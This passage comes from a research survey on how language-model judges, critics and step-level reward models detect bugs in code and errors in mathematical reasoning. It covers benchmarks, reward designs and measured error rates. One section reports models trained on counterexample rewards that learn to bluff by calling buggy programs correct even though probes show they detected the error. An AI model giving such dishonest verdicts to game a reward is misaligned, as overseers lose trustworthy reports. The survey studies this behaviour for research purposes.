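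The changes during training are better evidence, because the comparisons and the experts stayed the same. Consistency fell on both datasets after training on verdicts alone. Rewarding reasons raised it by 0.12 on HelpSteer3, which also supplied the training examples, but by only 0.01 on the creative-writing set, where other people had written the reasons. This improvement is less certain, because the judge may have learned partly what HelpSteer3's experts tend to mention.

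Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts with poor reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model that behaves well in training to hide its real aims. Their measurements show a mismatch in reasons but don't show any intention to deceive.

Code with a known bug allows a cleaner test, since a grader can check whether the judge named that bug.

### CriticGPT

A critic is a model that writes down the specific faults it finds. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an influential early critic that OpenAI trained based on GPT-4. It attached its comments to quoted parts of an answer.

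To get code with known bugs, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors were meant to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries. They then rated several critiques of each altered answer. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then used its scores to train CriticGPT.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who could run the code and spent a median of 50 minutes on each example. They wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the libraries involved. The researchers think that some people could have beaten the models, but that these contractors were typical of those who rate ChatGPT's answers.

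A second test used natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself and a human rater had already caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Preference is weaker evidence than a count of bugs caught, because it also depends on how the critique is written. Training on inserted bugs had a drawback here too, because CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

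Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also invented more. McAleese and colleagues used a search to control this trade. It generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of:

`reward model's score + c × number of quoted passages`

A larger value of c favors longer critiques, which find more real problems and raise more false ones. People working alone invented far fewer problems than the models. People who could delete or add to CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems.

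CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique led them to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater scored "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the critic's effect on raters, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem.

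In a test on difficult contest problems, contractors saw one passing and one failing program, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to choose the passing one without running any code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices. The test used early critics, which could not find the bugs.

Another experiment compared critics with classifiers, similar to scalar reward models, that were trained to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug in their written critiques about 54% of the time.

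### Current models on known bugs

Current models usually name the bug when they reject a short faulty program. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, the six main judges also had to explain each rejection and propose a fix. Language-model graders judged that 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections identified the planted bug. The graders had passed a test that required telling genuine explanations from ones rewritten to blame the wrong line.

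In one review, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a function for computing greatest common divisors. It explained that `gcd(35, 21)` calls `gcd(14, 21)`, which then calls itself with the same arguments, so the function would never finish. Its fix moved the remainder to the second argument, and the repaired function correctly returned 7.

Running the fixes gives evidence that does not depend on a grader's reading of the explanation. Overall, 93.1% of the fixes passed the task's tests, and 85.1% passed on the two Python test suites with the most thorough checks. A passing fix does not prove that the model found the original bug, because the model could have rewritten the function from the description.

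The models had more trouble naming bugs that nobody had planted. The study confirmed defects in 39 more programs that the benchmark labeled correct but at least one model had rejected. Many failed only in extreme cases, such as numbers too large for Java's integers. In 29 of the 39, a model that rejected the program had named the defect. In the other ten, the models rightly rejected the program but did not identify the confirmed defect.

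In hardware design, whether a judge that rejects buggy code has found the real bug depends heavily on the model. Mahmud checked the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections by 12 models and found that 94% named the real bug. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, rejecting 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explaining the bug in only 41%. In one design with a faulty reset, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the code for using a legal language feature, and neither mentioned the reset.

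Two language models graded these explanations, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation marked as false. The two graders favored explanations from their own companies' models by up to 9 points. Studies that use a single language model as the grader may therefore overstate how well models from the same company explain bugs.

Models do worse when they must also name the type of bug. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Jin and Chen found that models generally described what went wrong in a program but were much less reliable at explaining why. They often described other kinds of bug as missing logic. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since a developer could fix a wrong comparison operator even if the reviewer called it missing logic.

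Detection rates also depend on the kind of bug. Mahmud tested 12 models on 42 hardware designs, using both real mistakes by language models and artificial bugs made by changing one element, such as an operator. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). High detection rates on artificial bugs therefore probably overstate detection in ordinary work.

Code review in real projects is harder to score because no one has a complete list of the bugs. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested reviewers on discussions spanning several rounds of changes. It reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported defects that are real) and recall (the share of real defects that are reported). Two existing review tools had low F1 scores, mainly because they missed many defects. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did better than the other language models in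 most programming languages.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a way to collect known bugs from real projects. Its benchmark draws on 865 bugs that developers caught during review. The researchers also linked 736 later bug reports to the changes that introduced the bugs. These reports are especially useful for testing a reviewer because the developers let those bugs through.

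### How many alarms are real

A judge that rarely rejects correct code can still produce mostly false alarms if bugs are rare. Let q be the share of programs with a bug, d the share of buggy programs that the judge rejects, and f the share of correct programs that it rejects. The share of rejections that concern a real bug is:

`q·d / (q·d + (1 − q)·f)`

When asked for an explanation and a fix, the six models reviewing short functions rejected 99.2% of buggy programs and, with corrected labels, 5.9% of correct ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 programs as a realistic example.

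| Buggy programs | Bugs caught | False alarms | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 496 | 30 | 94% |
| 100 | 99 | 53 | 65% |
| 20 | 20 | 58 | 26% |

The judge is the same in every row. Half the programs in the top row are buggy, as in many benchmarks, so nearly every program the judge flags has a bug. If only 2% of programs are buggy, about three of every four it flags are correct.

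Asking the judge for only a verdict lowers its false alarm rate from 5.9% to 3.7%. If 100 of 1,000 pieces of code had bugs, it would raise 33 false alarms instead of 53 and catch about the same number of bugs. But the developer would not receive the explanations or the fixes, and the fixes would repair about 92 of the 100 bugs.

False alarms can also break working code if someone applies the proposed fixes. After the study excluded programs with real defects, 35 of 121 fixes for correct programs failed the tests or did not run.

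### Demanding an input that fails

A stricter test requires a judge that calls a program buggy to give a counterexample, an input on which the program gives the wrong result. Running the program on that input checks the claim, so a plausible explanation is not enough to pass. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) used this test on wrong solutions to programming problems. The model had to write a short script that printed a valid input on which the solution failed.

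In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens when a model trains on such a test. In one of their tasks, a function must return the nth term of an arithmetic sequence with first term a and step d. The correct function returns `a + (n - 1) * d`, and the faulty one returns `a + (n - 2) * d`. The checker accepts `tn_ap(1, 5, 2)` as a counterexample because the correct function returns 9 and the faulty one returns 7.

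A judge can sometimes pass even this test without understanding the bug. The two functions always differ by d, so any valid call with a nonzero d is a counterexample, and a model could find one by guessing. The rounding function in RM-Bench is a harder case because it fails only on some numbers ending in .5. A counterexample proves that the program fails, but the judge may still be unable to say which line is wrong.

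The test is also one-sided, because no single input can prove a program correct. The model in this experiment therefore received a reward b whenever it answered "correct", even if the program had a bug, which simulated bugs that a developer's tests miss. It received r for answering "buggy" with a valid counterexample and nothing if the counterexample failed.

Suppose the program is buggy and the model finds a valid counterexample with probability p. If the model bluffs by answering "correct", it always receives a reward of b. If it makes an honest attempt, its average reward is p·r, where r is the reward for a valid counterexample. For one small coding model, p was 0.735 before this training. If b and r are both 1, an honest attempt averages only 0.735, so training favors bluffing. The attempt has the higher average reward only if r is more than 1/0.735, or about 1.36, times b.

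Code experiments with two small models fit this rule, but training also rewarded the models for answering "correct" on correct programs, and they carried this habit over to buggy ones. When p·r was 1.25 times b, honest answers on buggy programs fell almost to zero at first and were still recovering when training ended.

Rewarding the models too much for finding bugs caused the opposite problem. When p·r was twice b, the two models still accepted 79% and 78% of correct programs, about as many as before. When it was three times b, they accepted only 45% and 52%, and flagged 93% and 87% of buggy programs. They earned nothing for calling a correct program buggy, but the reward for saying "buggy" on faulty programs made them say it more often on correct ones too. Each of these settings had one run per model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

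A bluffing model may still have the information it needs to answer honestly. Bottman and Oblomkov showed this on a logic task where a model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Before training, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations to tell statements that follow from those that don't. In models that had learned to bluff, the same classifier was given one random statement of each kind and still ranked the two correctly 92% to 99% of the time. A judge that gives a wrong verdict may therefore still have detected the error.

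### Debuggers that edit correct code

When a model is asked to repair a program, its edits imply where the bug is. An edit to a program that already works is usually a false alarm. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) found in *PreciseCoder* that a common training method makes such edits more frequent.

Researchers gave models programs with a single faulty line and rewarded any repair that passed the tests. This raised the share of successful repairs, but it also rewarded models that rewrote much more than the faulty line. When asked to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct, the models left fewer of them unchanged than before training.

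PreciseCoder adds a reward for precise edits. To check an edit, the method takes the known correct repair, replaces the relevant part with the model's edit, and runs the tests. It also finds the smallest part of the edit that still fixes the bug. Precision is roughly the share of edited lines that the fix needed, and recall is the share of bugs fixed. The reward combines the test result with F1:

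`reward = 2/3 × (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) + 1/3 × F1`

Suppose one repair changes only the faulty line, another changes that line and four others, and both pass the tests. A reward based only on tests gives both repairs 1. PreciseCoder also gives the first repair 1, but it gives the second about 0.78 because a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1 produce an F1 of 1/3. The training method rescales the two parts of the reward separately before using them.

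Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct programs that the model left unchanged, then the percentage that failed their tests after the model's edits.

| Model | Before training | Tests only | PreciseCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.6 / 19.3 | 19.3 / 17.8 | 48.0 / 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.6 / 18.7 | 30.7 / 11.4 | 51.6 / 11.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1 / 15.5 | 26.9 / 12.6 | 45.8 / 11.1 |

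PreciseCoder's training included no correct programs, and its reward gave no credit for leaving code unchanged. Its restraint came from learning to make precise edits. This restraint did little, if anything, to reduce its ability to repair bugs. The 9B model fixed 62.5% of faulty programs, compared with 63.9% after training on tests alone, and the 27B model fixed 79.3%, compared with 76.3%.

Many unnecessary edits are harmless. After training on tests alone, the models edited more correct programs than before but broke fewer of them. The false alarms are still a problem for reviewers, who have to read every changed line. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of four frontier models on this test, edited 52% of the correct programs. These rates probably overstate false alarms in ordinary review, because a request to fix a program implies something is wrong with it.

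The models' written reasoning suggests how the restraint works. On correct programs, the 9B PreciseCoder model proposed 27.6 possible bugs per 1,000 words, compared with 10.8 for the version trained on tests alone. The PreciseCoder model left 68% of programs unchanged in the quarter where it proposed the most bugs, but only 21% in the quarter where it proposed the fewest. Zhan and colleagues infer that it learned to examine possible bugs and reject those it could not support.

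### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A critic can also supply evidence to another judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a strong model's criticism helps a weaker model label answers as correct or incorrect. The test used 976 programming contest problems and 120 visual grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples.

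In each test, a strong model wrote an answer and argued for it. In the debate condition, a second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the first model's answer and arguments.

The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for identifying correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts, first without a critic and then with one.

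| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change in macro-F1 | Judge's own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% / 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |

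The critic helped in three of the five pairings, though the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. In these three, the share of wrong answers that the judges endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct answers about as often as before. On code, a critic could help by supplying an input that makes the program fail, which the judge could then trace.

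In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, and the judges checked less once they saw a critique, tending to summarize the disagreement instead. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both weak in the same pairings, the experiment cannot show whether either one alone would have been enough. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring both before using a critic to produce training labels.

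On code, a critic helped more than a second model that argued for its own answer, so the benefit did not come simply from using more computation. Longer debates did not help either. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening message, and in the successful pairings, judges who also saw replies reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

In those pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so using the critic's verdicts directly would have produced labels of about the same quality. A separate judge is more useful when developers do not trust the critic's claims.

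## Errors in mathematical and logical reasoning

A solution can reach the right answer through an invalid step, so checking only the final answer can miss the error. Here is an invented solution to the question "What is 16/64 of 20?"

| Step | Text | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We need 16/64 × 20. | yes |
| 2 | The digit 6 appears on the top and the bottom, so we cancel it: 16/64 = 1/4. | no |
| 3 | 1/4 × 20 = 5, so the answer is 5. | relies on step 2 |

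A script that compares the final answer with the known one gives this solution full marks, because 16/64 of 20 is 5. A step-by-step check fails it at step 2, because crossing out digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. The mistake is easy to miss because the equation in step 2 happens to be true.

Step 3 is harder to label because its arithmetic is right but it depends on an invalid step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids this problem by labeling the partial solution up to each step rather than each step in isolation. Once a partial solution contains an error, every longer one does too. The labels here are therefore correct, wrong, and wrong, and a checker has to find where they change.

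In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked solutions by 12 open models, mostly from 2024. Among solutions with the right final answer, they found an invalid step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a reward based only on final answers cannot show whether they do.

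People also struggle to find errors in reasoning. Zheng and colleagues used experts who had doctoral-level training and could see a reference solution, but still discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts could not agree. Among the remaining faulty Omni-MATH solutions, the first three experts agreed immediately on only 48%.

### General judges on logic and mathematics

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges prefer correct answers over wrong ones on hard questions. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each pair consists of one correct and one wrong answer to the same question. Of the 350 pairs, 98 are on logic and other reasoning puzzles, 56 on mathematics, 42 on programming, and the rest on college-level exam questions.

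In one pair, the question limits the total output power of a noisy communication channel. The wrong answer takes that total as the signal power alone, even though it includes the noise, and gets a capacity of 0.79 bits instead of 0.5.

Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders. It passed a pair if it chose the correct answer both times, or chose it once and declared a tie the other time. The table gives the pass rates. All the general models except GPT-4o in the first row wrote their own answer before judging.

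| Judge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Code | All 350 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

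A judge that guessed at random would choose correctly in both orders only 25% of the time, although Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's first result as no better than guessing. Because a judge must be right in both orders, the early judges' low scores include inconsistent verdicts as well as wrong ones. Reward models score each answer separately, so guessing would give them 50%. Four of the five tested scored exactly 50% on code, but all five scored between 64% and 84% on mathematics.

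Reasoning models soon left little room for improvement on parts of the benchmark. OpenAI's o3-mini judged every code pair and about 90% of the reasoning pairs correctly. Most of its mistakes were on the exam questions, which depend more on knowledge.

Tan and colleagues also had four of the models solve the problems. All four were better at solving the programming problems than at judging them, and the reverse was true in mathematics. GPT-4o, for example, solved 73.8% of the programming problems but passed on 59.5% of the pairs. In mathematics, it solved 58.9% and passed on 75.0%. Because the two-order rule makes judging look harder than it is, the gap in programming is probably smaller than it appears, and the advantage for judging in mathematics may be larger.

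JudgeBench labels an answer correct if its final result is correct, so it would count the digit-canceling solution as correct. A judge can therefore choose the correct answer by solving the problem itself and picking the answer that matches its own, without checking the reasoning in either one.

### What a reference answer adds

Judging is much easier when the judge is given the right answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one wrong solution. The judge classified one solution at a time as correct or wrong, with or without a reference answer.

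Qwen3-32B was right 95.8% of the time when given the reference answer and 78.9% without it. Eleven of the 12 judges lost between 6 and 19 percentage points without the reference answer, and the other, a 1-billion-parameter model, scored below chance either way. Having the reference answer mattered more than the judge's size. Qwen3-4B scored 92.0% with it, while the far larger Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 80.2% without it.

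Even with a reference answer, judges still rejected answers that listed the right values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified. Yan and colleagues built a harder set from 1,000 solutions on which five strong judges had split three to two. GPT-4o scored highest on it, at 72.6%, but 709 of the solutions are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%.

The researchers also tested reward models on VerifyBench without reference answers, checking only whether they scored the correct solution in each pair higher. Four general reward models ranked 62% to 70% of the pairs correctly, and two built for mathematics ranked 76% and 78%. On the older RewardBench, the general models did better than the mathematics models. The mathematics models have 72 billion parameters and the general ones at most 20 billion, so size may explain part of their lead on VerifyBench.

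A reference answer does not help detect an invalid step that leads to the right result. Proofs have no final answer to compare, so Yan and colleagues left them out.

### How step checkers get their labels

A process reward model scores each step, so it could catch the canceled digit. To train one, researchers need solutions with labeled steps. The most direct way to get the labels is to pay people to write them, as OpenAI did for PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels for mathematics solutions.

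A cheaper method, which the Math-Shepherd model made popular, estimates a step's quality from what happens afterwards. A language model continues the solution from that step many times, and a script checks the final answers:

`step score = continuations that reach the known answer / continuations sampled`

This method fails on the digit-canceling solution. After step 2, only 1/4 × 20 remains, so nearly every continuation reaches 5, and the invalid step gets a score close to 1. Zheng and colleagues point out that right answers often follow invalid steps on hard problems. They also note that the scores depend on the model that writes the continuations.

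A similar problem arises when a model makes a mistake and then corrects it. The solution still reaches the right answer, so the faulty step gets a good score. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to read the later steps and mark the faulty step as incorrect if they fixed a flaw in it.

The newest method uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs in numbered steps, with each step in both prose and Lean. The models did not receive Lean's output, so they could not correct their mistakes. If Lean rejected a step, that step and all later ones counted as wrong.

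Lean can also reject a valid step because of a coding error. A second model therefore read each error message to try to separate coding errors from mathematical ones. After filtering, the dataset had 10,634 proofs with 152,005 steps, all labeled automatically.

The labels on wrong steps are still noisy. In the two largest classes of mathematical error that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues kept, Claude Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 sampled steps to be correct. Claude may have missed some errors, but the researchers think most of the 13 are correct steps whose Lean code failed. The labels on correct proofs seem better, since Claude disputed only 1 of 52 in an earlier check.

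They used the data to train small Qwen3 models that reason about a proof and then label every step. For a proof with an error, the reward is:

`reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps labeled correct) × (share of wrong steps labeled wrong) + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)`

Suppose the last two steps of a six-step proof are wrong and the checker flags only the last. It accepts all of the correct steps and catches half of the wrong ones, so it scores 0.7 × 1 × 1/2 + 0.3 = 0.65, where the 0.3 is for the overall verdict. If it marks every step correct, it scores 0. If it marks every step wrong, the product is zero and it scores only the 0.3 for the verdict. Multiplying the two shares removes most of the benefit of giving every step the same label.

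### Finding the first wrong step

Researchers locate the first error by choosing a cutoff and taking the first step that scores below it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, uses a cutoff of 0.5. If a checker scored the three steps of the fraction problem 0.97, 0.31 and 0.12, the first error would be at step 2. If all three scores were above 0.5, the solution would count as correct. A general language model needs no cutoff because it can identify the first wrong step directly.

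ProcessBench measures two accuracies. One is the share of faulty solutions for which the checker finds the exact step where the first error occurs, and the other is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The benchmark combines them as a harmonic mean, which its makers call F1:

`F1 = 2 × (accuracy on faulty solutions) × (accuracy on correct solutions) / (sum of the two accuracies)`

This differs from the usual F1, which combines precision and recall. A checker that accepts everything scores 100% on correct solutions and 0% on incorrect ones, so its F1 is 0, although the plain average is 50%. Math-Shepherd shows a similar imbalance on Omni-MATH. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) reports that it accepted 73.0% of the correct solutions but located only 14.2% of the errors, for an F1 of 23.8.

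### Step checkers and general models in 2024 and 2025

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions to problems from grade-school to olympiad level. Zheng and colleagues used it to compare process reward models with general models instructed to review each step. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Checker | Type | Grade school | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | trained on continuation scores | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
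| Skywork-PRM-7B | process reward model | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | trained on human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | general | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | general, reasoning | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | general, reasoning | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The general models did better than the process reward models, especially on hard problems. They could reason about a step before judging it, whereas the process reward models scored it directly. One faulty solution assumes that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). QwQ-32B-Preview tested this with θ = 30° and found that the two sides had opposite signs.

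Human labels also seem to have helped. The model trained on them did much better on Omni-MATH than the other two process reward models, but its base model was different from Math-Shepherd's, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests which kinds of error process reward models and general models miss. GPT-4o altered correct solutions to introduce particular flaws, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a theorem that does not apply. People scored 83.8, the best general model 68.8, and the best process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, 68.2. Its lowest score was 50.4, on redundant steps. A redundant step can be valid, so some of the flaws it missed are not mathematical mistakes.

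Later benchmarks used harder problems. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built Hard2Verify by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt 80 recent competition problems, most of which asked for proofs or other open-ended answers. Mathematicians then spent over 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it lacked sufficient support, even if its conclusion was true.

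In finding the first error in a solution, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Pandit and colleagues' benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5, while GPT-5 scored 69.7 on the latter benchmark. Random guessing would score far below the 50 that Pandit and colleagues assume, because the checker has to pick the exact step and the solutions average about nine steps.

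The weaker checkers failed mostly by accepting nearly every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held for all inputs after showing it for only one. The human experts rejected the step, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the gap. More reasoning helped; gpt-oss-120B's F1 for labeling every step rose from 61.5 at low effort to 74.6 at high effort.

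### The same comparison in 2026

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared small trained checkers with current general models on the same items. The first four rows of the table use the same 4-billion-parameter model, and the three trained versions received the same number of training updates.

| Checker | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 53.8 |
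| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 52.4 |
| Trained on human step labels (PRM800K) | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean step labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 66.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 83.2 |

The columns use different measures. LeanPRM-Bench counts the proofs in which the model labels every step correctly, and ProcessBench uses F1. The other two judge each solution as a whole and average the accuracy on correct solutions with the accuracy on faulty ones, so guessing gives 50%. The untrained model can score below that on Hard2Verify because unreadable answers count as wrong.

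A small checker can match much larger general models on solutions similar to its training data. The version trained on human labels beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ProcessBench, which has shorter solutions of this kind. But on IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded olympiad proofs, both trained checkers scored at least 15 points below the general models.

Training on the Lean labels gave better results than training on the human ones on every benchmark except ProcessBench. Part of the difference may come from the material, because the Lean data consist of proofs and PRM800K does not. LeanPRM-Bench also favors the Lean-trained checker, since its proofs and labels come from the same process as the training data. The gains of 9 to 10 points on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence, because people labeled both.

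Training the model to solve problems raised its accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its scores as a checker stayed level or fell. On CodeJudgeBench, by contrast, training a model to solve mathematics and coding problems made it a better judge of code. The models, training and tests all differed, and any of these may explain the different results.

Ordinary software can also do some of the checking. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* adds a program that checks whether calculations are carried out correctly, so the learned model can be used mainly to check the reasoning. This raised F1 from 60.2 to 68.5 on Omni-MATH and from 62.1 to 69.8 on another olympiad set.

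### Giving the judge a list of typical errors

A general judge can also become more specialized without training. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) gave one a list of mistakes that models often make in a particular field.

A language model writes the list of errors from failed solutions. It first shortens each solution to the steps that affected the final answer, leaving out abandoned attempts. It then compares this summary with the correct answer, if there is one, and writes down what went wrong. Each entry has a short description, a keyword and instructions for recognizing the error. The lists for coding, mathematics and chemical engineering have between 234 and 296 entries.

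When a new solution arrives, the judge picks the keywords that fit it and checks only the entries under those keywords. If any entry applies, the judge rejects the solution.

Weir and colleagues tested the lists with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Each cell in the table gives the result without the list, then with it. The rates for correct solutions are calculated from the published averages.

| Domain | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions accepted | Average of the two |
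|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-Bench) | 12% / 63% | 100% / 72% | 56.1 / 67.7 |
| Mathematics | 16% / 61% | 91% / 56% | 53.8 / 58.6 |
| Chemical engineering | 78% / 83% | 58% / 60% | 67.9 / 71.2 |
| Philosophy and psychology | 23% / 34% | 92% / 79% | 57.1 / 56.7 |

The list made the judge much stricter in coding and mathematics. This clearly helped in coding, because the judge had accepted nearly everything before. In mathematics, the judge caught many more wrong solutions but also rejected 44% of the correct ones, so the average rose by only 5 points. The list did not help overall in philosophy and psychology, where it is also harder to tell which answers are correct.

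These tests are small, with 73 solutions in coding and 124 in mathematics, and the results depend on the model. When Qwen3-235B wrote the lists and judged the solutions, its average rose from 60.0 to 67.4 in chemical engineering but fell from 63.4 to 53.6 in coding.

The judge often missed errors that were on the list. Weir and colleagues tested it on the same solutions they had used to make the lists, so every wrong solution had contributed to an entry. It rejected only 44% of the wrong coding solutions and 43% of the wrong mathematics solutions. A longer list would not fix this, because the judge already had the relevant entries.

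The lists may still be useful for training. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with a list-based judge solved 15.2% of a set of competition problems, compared with 10.5% when the same judge had no list and 16.1% when rewards were based on known answers. All three figures are the best scores reached during training, so they are somewhat inflated.

### Transfer from mathematics to code and text

On the Themis benchmark, reward models' skill at judging mathematics carried over to self-contained contest programs but helped little in judging bug fixes from real projects. Transfer to arguments in prose also appears weak. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a given text, notes that process reward models trained on mathematics and code have trouble with textual reasoning, where errors concern meaning and can be ambiguous. Evidence is limited because most step-level benchmarks cover mathematics.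 *LSR-Ben* (2026) was built to extend coverage to logic and science.

Step checkers for code are still scarce. *Keep the Lineages Alive* found only two in September 2026 and could use neither in its experiments because of problems with licenses, model weights or fit to the task. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a step, since a line of code may make sense only once the rest of the program exists, whereas a line of a proof should follow from the lines before it. *FunPRM* (2026) avoids this problem by asking models to split their programs into functions and scoring each function as a step.

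Other step checkers for code have narrow purposes. *SecCodePRM* (2026) scores unfinished code for security flaws only. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a checker for the reasoning of models that write tests to expose bugs. The checker's labels matched human-verified labels on 77.1% of steps.

Some steps in code don't need a learned checker. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) asks models to predict the values of variables at points inside a program. GPT-4o judged such predictions correctly 72.6% of the time, whereas running the program gives the exact values.

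## Giving the judge test results

Running a program shows what it does on a given input, so a judge does not have to work that out by reading the code. But the result covers only the inputs tested, and it reveals a bug only if someone knows what the output should have been.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. This is the middle number after sorting, or the average of the two middle numbers if the list has an even length. One answer (invented) is:

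```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The function works for lists of odd length, but it never averages, so `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 3 instead of 2.5.

A judge that only reads the code can find the bug by noticing the missing average or by tracing a list of even length. If it traces [3, 1, 2] instead, it gets the correct answer, 2, and may accept the function.

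Suppose the task comes with two tests, which check that `median([3, 1, 2])` is 2 and that `median([5])` is 5. The function passes both, which gives the judge more reason to rate it correct even though the bug is still there.

A judge that writes its own tests might check that `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` is 2.5, which exposes the bug. It might also check that `median([1, 2, 2, 3])` is 2, a test that both the faulty function and a correct one pass. If the judge misses the averaging rule, it may write a test that requires `median([1, 2])` to be 2. Researchers call a test like this toxic, because the faulty function passes it and a correct one fails by returning 1.5.

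### Judging with and without the output

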